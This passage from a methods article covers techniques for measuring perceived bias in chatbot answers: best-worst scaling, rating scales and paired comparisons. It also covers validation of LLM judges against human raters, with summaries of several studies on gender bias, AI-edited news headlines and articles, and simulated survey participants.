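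Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the two methods in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, either by rating each term from −4 to 4 on a nine-point scale or by choosing the most positive and most negative terms in a set of four. Both methods used about 64,000 judgments. They repeatedly split the judgments randomly in half, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation, called split-half reliability, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

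The gap was much wider for 83 positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong". Their reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Because these phrases are all positive, they differ less from one another than the full list does. That would lower reliability under either method, but it fell much further with ratings. People were also inconsistent when they rated the same term twice. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average.

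Kiritchenko and Mohammad equalized only the number of judgments between the two methods. Best-worst scaling needed three judgments per term to match the reliability of ten ratings per term. But each judgment requires reading four terms, so three judgments take twelve readings, compared with ten for the rating scale. The extra reading takes almost no time when the items are single words. With 300-word chatbot answers, a set of four takes about five minutes to read, and reading takes up most of the annotator's time, so the advantage they found for best-worst scaling could disappear.

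Best-worst scaling has also produced fairly repeatable scores for offensiveness and bias. For *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) had 725 crowd workers compare 6,000 Reddit comments for offensiveness, with six people judging each set. Split-half reliability was 0.86 to 0.88. Hada and colleagues argue that comparisons also help with desensitization, because someone who has read many offensive comments can still tell which of two mild ones is worse.

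*Fifty Shades of Bias* (Hada, Seth and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study to this subject. Twenty people at Microsoft Research India compared, in sets of four, 1,000 short texts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, choosing the most and least negatively gender-biased text in each set. Two or three people judged each set, and reliability was 0.86. All the raters were from India and had a basic understanding of gender bias, so other readers might rank the texts differently.

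Neither study had people rate the same texts on a scale, so neither shows that comparisons measure bias better than ratings do. The choice may matter little when there are many raters. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* found that group-level scores for first impressions of faces correlated almost perfectly between the two methods.

### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons can rank responses, but they can't show whether even the least biased one is acceptable. In the Bradley-Terry example, adding 5 to all four scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The same choices could come from four fairly balanced responses or four heavily biased ones. Best-worst scores have the same limitation, because the four scores in a set always add up to zero.

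Scores in the gender bias study run from 0 to 1, but the comparisons behind them don't show where bias begins. The researchers read the texts and chose cut-offs of 0.316 and 0.579. They describe the 364 texts in the lowest group as largely neutral and the 388 in the highest as mostly explicit comparisons or stereotypes. The 248 in between were a mixture of neutral statements and texts that mentioned gender without an explicit stereotype. Another team could reasonably have chosen different cut-offs.

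A researcher can link Bradley-Terry scores to perceived levels of bias by having people also rate some of the compared responses from 1 to 10. For example, responses with scores near 1.4 might get ratings near 6, and those with scores near 0 might get ratings near 3. Including the same reference responses in later studies also lets researchers compare a new model with an old one.

### Checking an LLM judge

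When people rate a sample of responses to check an LLM judge, they should get the same text, question and labels as the judge. Otherwise, they could disagree with the judge because their instructions were different.

Researchers usually report the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating. They often compare it with the correlation between two individual people's ratings. This comparison makes the judge look too good, because almost anything that tracks human opinion will correlate better with an average than with one person's ratings.

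In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots answer users differently depending on the user's name. They used LLM judges to score the answers from 1 to 5 for technicality and helpfulness. To check the judges, they had five people rate a sample of 198 answers, with three ratings per answer. The LLM judges agreed with the human average more closely than the people agreed with each other, which the researchers say is probably because averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings.

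It is possible to estimate a fairer comparison. If two people's ratings have a correlation of *r*, one person's ratings should correlate with the average of *k* other people's by:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

For technicality, *r* was 0.34, so one more person should have a correlation of about 0.46 with the average of three others.

| Quality | Judge and average of three people | One person and another | One person and average of three others (estimated) |
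|---|---|---|---|
| Technicality | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Helpfulness | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The judges still outperform a single person, but by less than the original comparison suggests. The estimate assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent.

For each quality, Abeliuk and colleagues reported the model judge whose scores correlated best with the human ratings. This probably raised the reported correlations too, because the judge that does best on one sample does so partly by chance. Researchers should test that judge on new responses.

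### What a high correlation can hide

A judge can have a perfect correlation with people and still give misleading scores. Here are invented ratings of five responses on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge P | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Judge Q | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |

Both judges' ratings have a correlation of 1.00 with people's ratings. But judge P's ratings are always 2 points too high, and judge Q's cover only half the range, although their average is right. If a company reviews every response that scores 7 or more, it will review two responses using people's ratings, three using judge P's and none using judge Q's.

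Plotting the judge's ratings against people's reveals both problems. In the CAB study's plot, for example, people's ratings covered a narrower range than the judge's. If the points lie close to a straight line, the researcher can use that line to convert the judge's ratings to the scale of people's ratings. The researcher should check the line again whenever the judge or the kind of response changes.

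Judges may also favor certain numbers. Licht and colleagues had language models score texts from 1 to 9, and the scores bunched around a few points. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign ads either a 1 or an 8, while scores from human comparisons were spread much more evenly.

A partial remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. If a model gives a 60% chance to 6, 30% to 7 and 10% to 8, its score is 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.5 instead of 6. In the tests by Licht and colleagues, these weighted scores were better overall than the models' direct scores or their paired comparisons.

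The calculation is awkward on a scale from 1 to 10. Models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and some models split "10" into two tokens, the first of which is "1". A model about to write "10" can therefore look as if it is giving the lowest score. Licht and colleagues ended their scale at 9 for this reason.

### Judges that match people well

Some model judges' ratings do track human ratings closely. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, compared ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt when the user had a typically male or female name. GPT-4o judged whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype. On a sample of 50 pairs, its ratings correlated at 0.86 with crowd workers' average ratings. In the 2026 grading-scale study by Li and colleagues, students and models also gave similar toxicity scores.

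A judge that works well for one kind of bias may not work well for another. Eloundou and colleagues compared White names with names associated with other races, and found a correlation of 0.76 for Black names, 0.75 for Asian names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic names. A company that had checked its judge only on gender would have overestimated its reliability on race.

The 50 gender pairs also covered the full range of the judge's ratings, although the judge found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pairs. Covering the range is sensible, since a random sample of 50 would probably have contained no harmful pairs. But it makes a high correlation easier to achieve, and it doesn't show how many of the pairs the judge flags in ordinary use actually contain harmful stereotypes. To find that out, people would need to rate a sample of the flagged pairs.

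### Word changes that models noticed more than people did

Language models can also overestimate how much a change in wording affects readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini soften emotional words in ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning news outlet. In one headline, "attack" became "criticism". The researchers then showed 176 Republicans the original or softened version of each headline, chosen at random, and later asked them to rate its anti-conservative bias from 0 to 6.

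Participants rated the softened headlines only 0.09 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also had o3-mini answer as 176 simulated participants, each given the age, gender, race and attitudes of a real participant. The difference among the simulated participants was 0.44 points. Five other OpenAI models also showed significant differences of at least 0.24 points.

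However, people could detect the word changes. A separate group of 100 Republicans or conservatives saw both versions side by side and rated the originals 63.1 out of 100 for bias and the softened versions 59.4, a small but statistically significant difference. This is equivalent to about 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, which is at the edge of the main experiment's margin of error. The main experiment therefore can't rule out a small effect, but it does rule out one as large as o3-mini predicted.

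People who see two versions of an answer together look for differences, while a chatbot user normally sees only one answer. So a paired comparison may detect an improvement too small for users to notice.

In a second experiment, o3-mini rewrote whole sentences. In one headline, it changed the description of a policy from "a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time, 176 conservatives rated the rewritten headlines 0.34 points less biased, while 172 liberals' ratings of bias against their own side did not differ significantly. The difference was again larger among simulated conservatives than among real ones, at 0.96 points.

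Some of the improvement may have come from changes in content. When other conservatives compared the original and rewritten headlines, they said a factual claim had changed in 38% of their judgments, compared with 24% for the word swaps. The simulated participants were also playing a role, which is a different task from scoring a response against a rubric. Still, the results are a good reason not to use simulated readers to decide whether a rewrite has made an answer seem less biased. GPT-5, the newest of the six models, made the largest overestimates on three of the four questions in the second experiment.

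### Articles written or edited by AI

Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, tested an LLM judge on longer texts. They had GPT-4o edit each of 11 news articles and write a new article on the same topic. Six people then rated all the versions from −3 to 3 on several qualities. For political bias, −3 meant left-leaning and 3 meant right-leaning.

The judge, adapted from an existing media bias tool, matched the human ratings 21% of the time for political bias, 30% for gender bias and 39% for racial bias. Random guessing on a seven-point scale would match about 14% of the time. The judge rated almost every neutral article as left-leaning but was fairly accurate on right-leaning ones.

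These figures probably make the judge look worse than it was, because an exact match is a strict test and six people recruited for convenience are a weak standard. The tool's prompts were also written for political lean, so the researchers had to modify them for gender and race. The study is stronger evidence that this judge's political ratings were too far left than that LLM judges can't rate bias.

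In Kaeberlein and Alikhani's study, articles that readers had rated as left-leaning typically moved 0.71 points to the right after AI editing, and right-leaning ones moved 0.75 points to the left, although only the first shift was statistically significant. Kaeberlein and Alikhani conclude that AI pushes articles toward neutrality, but some movement toward the middle would occur even if the editing had changed nothing, because an extreme average from six people is partly chance and a second set of ratings would usually be less extreme. Having people rate the original articles twice would show how much of the shift to expect without any editing.

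### Rating texts made one-sided on purpose

A manipulation check tests whether a deliberate edit to a text changes what people perceive. Researchers normally use it to check that the edit worked, but it can also check a rating scale. If an edit clearly makes a response more one-sided, the scores on a good scale should reflect that.

For example, a researcher could write a minimum-wage answer with four arguments on each side and then remove the arguments against a raise one at a time, adding neutral background to keep the length the same. Each rater would see only one version. The researcher would also include a version that is equally rude about both sides, which shouldn't seem any more one-sided. The results might look like this:

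| Arguments for and against | Average rating for one-sidedness |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2.8 |
| 4 and 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 and 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 6.3 |
| 4 and 0 | 8.4 |
| 4 and 4, with a rude tone | 4.1 |

In these invented results, the scale puts the versions in the right order. But rudeness adds 1.3 points, so the question partly measures tone. The researcher should tell raters more clearly to ignore tone, and should repeat the test by removing arguments for a raise, in case the ratings respond to slant in only one direction.

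The test needs more raters when the differences between neighboring versions are smaller. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference requires about 100 raters per version, and detecting the 0.4-point difference between the first two versions requires about 610. If a smaller study doesn't detect that difference, the scale isn't necessarily faulty.

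If the ratings don't change, either the scale is insensitive or the versions hardly differ. Having other people compare the versions side by side can help show which is true. Feroz and Kunst did this, and also had people check whether each pair of headlines conveyed the same information.

The gender bias study provides a rough check of best-worst scaling. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the study's texts from starting sentences that contained a stereotype, mentioned gender without a stereotype, or did neither. All the texts that began with a stereotype fell in the most biased group, along with a third of those that began with only a mention of gender. This shows that the method can detect obvious bias, but rating ordinary chatbot answers requires finer distinctions.

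### Choosing a method

| Purpose | Method |
|---|---|
| Find out how biased a response seems on its own | Ratings from 1 to 10 or on a shorter scale |
| Rank a few long responses | Paired comparison |
| Rank hundreds of short texts | Best-worst scaling |
| Detect a small difference between two versions | Paired comparison |
| Find out whether users would notice that difference | Ratings by separate groups who each see one version |
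| Decide whether the least biased response is acceptable | Ratings, with a cut-off chosen in advance |
| Score thousands of responses | An LLM judge, checked against people for order, level and range |
| Test whether a scale measures one-sidedness | Manipulation check |
| Detect unequal treatment of users | Matched prompts |
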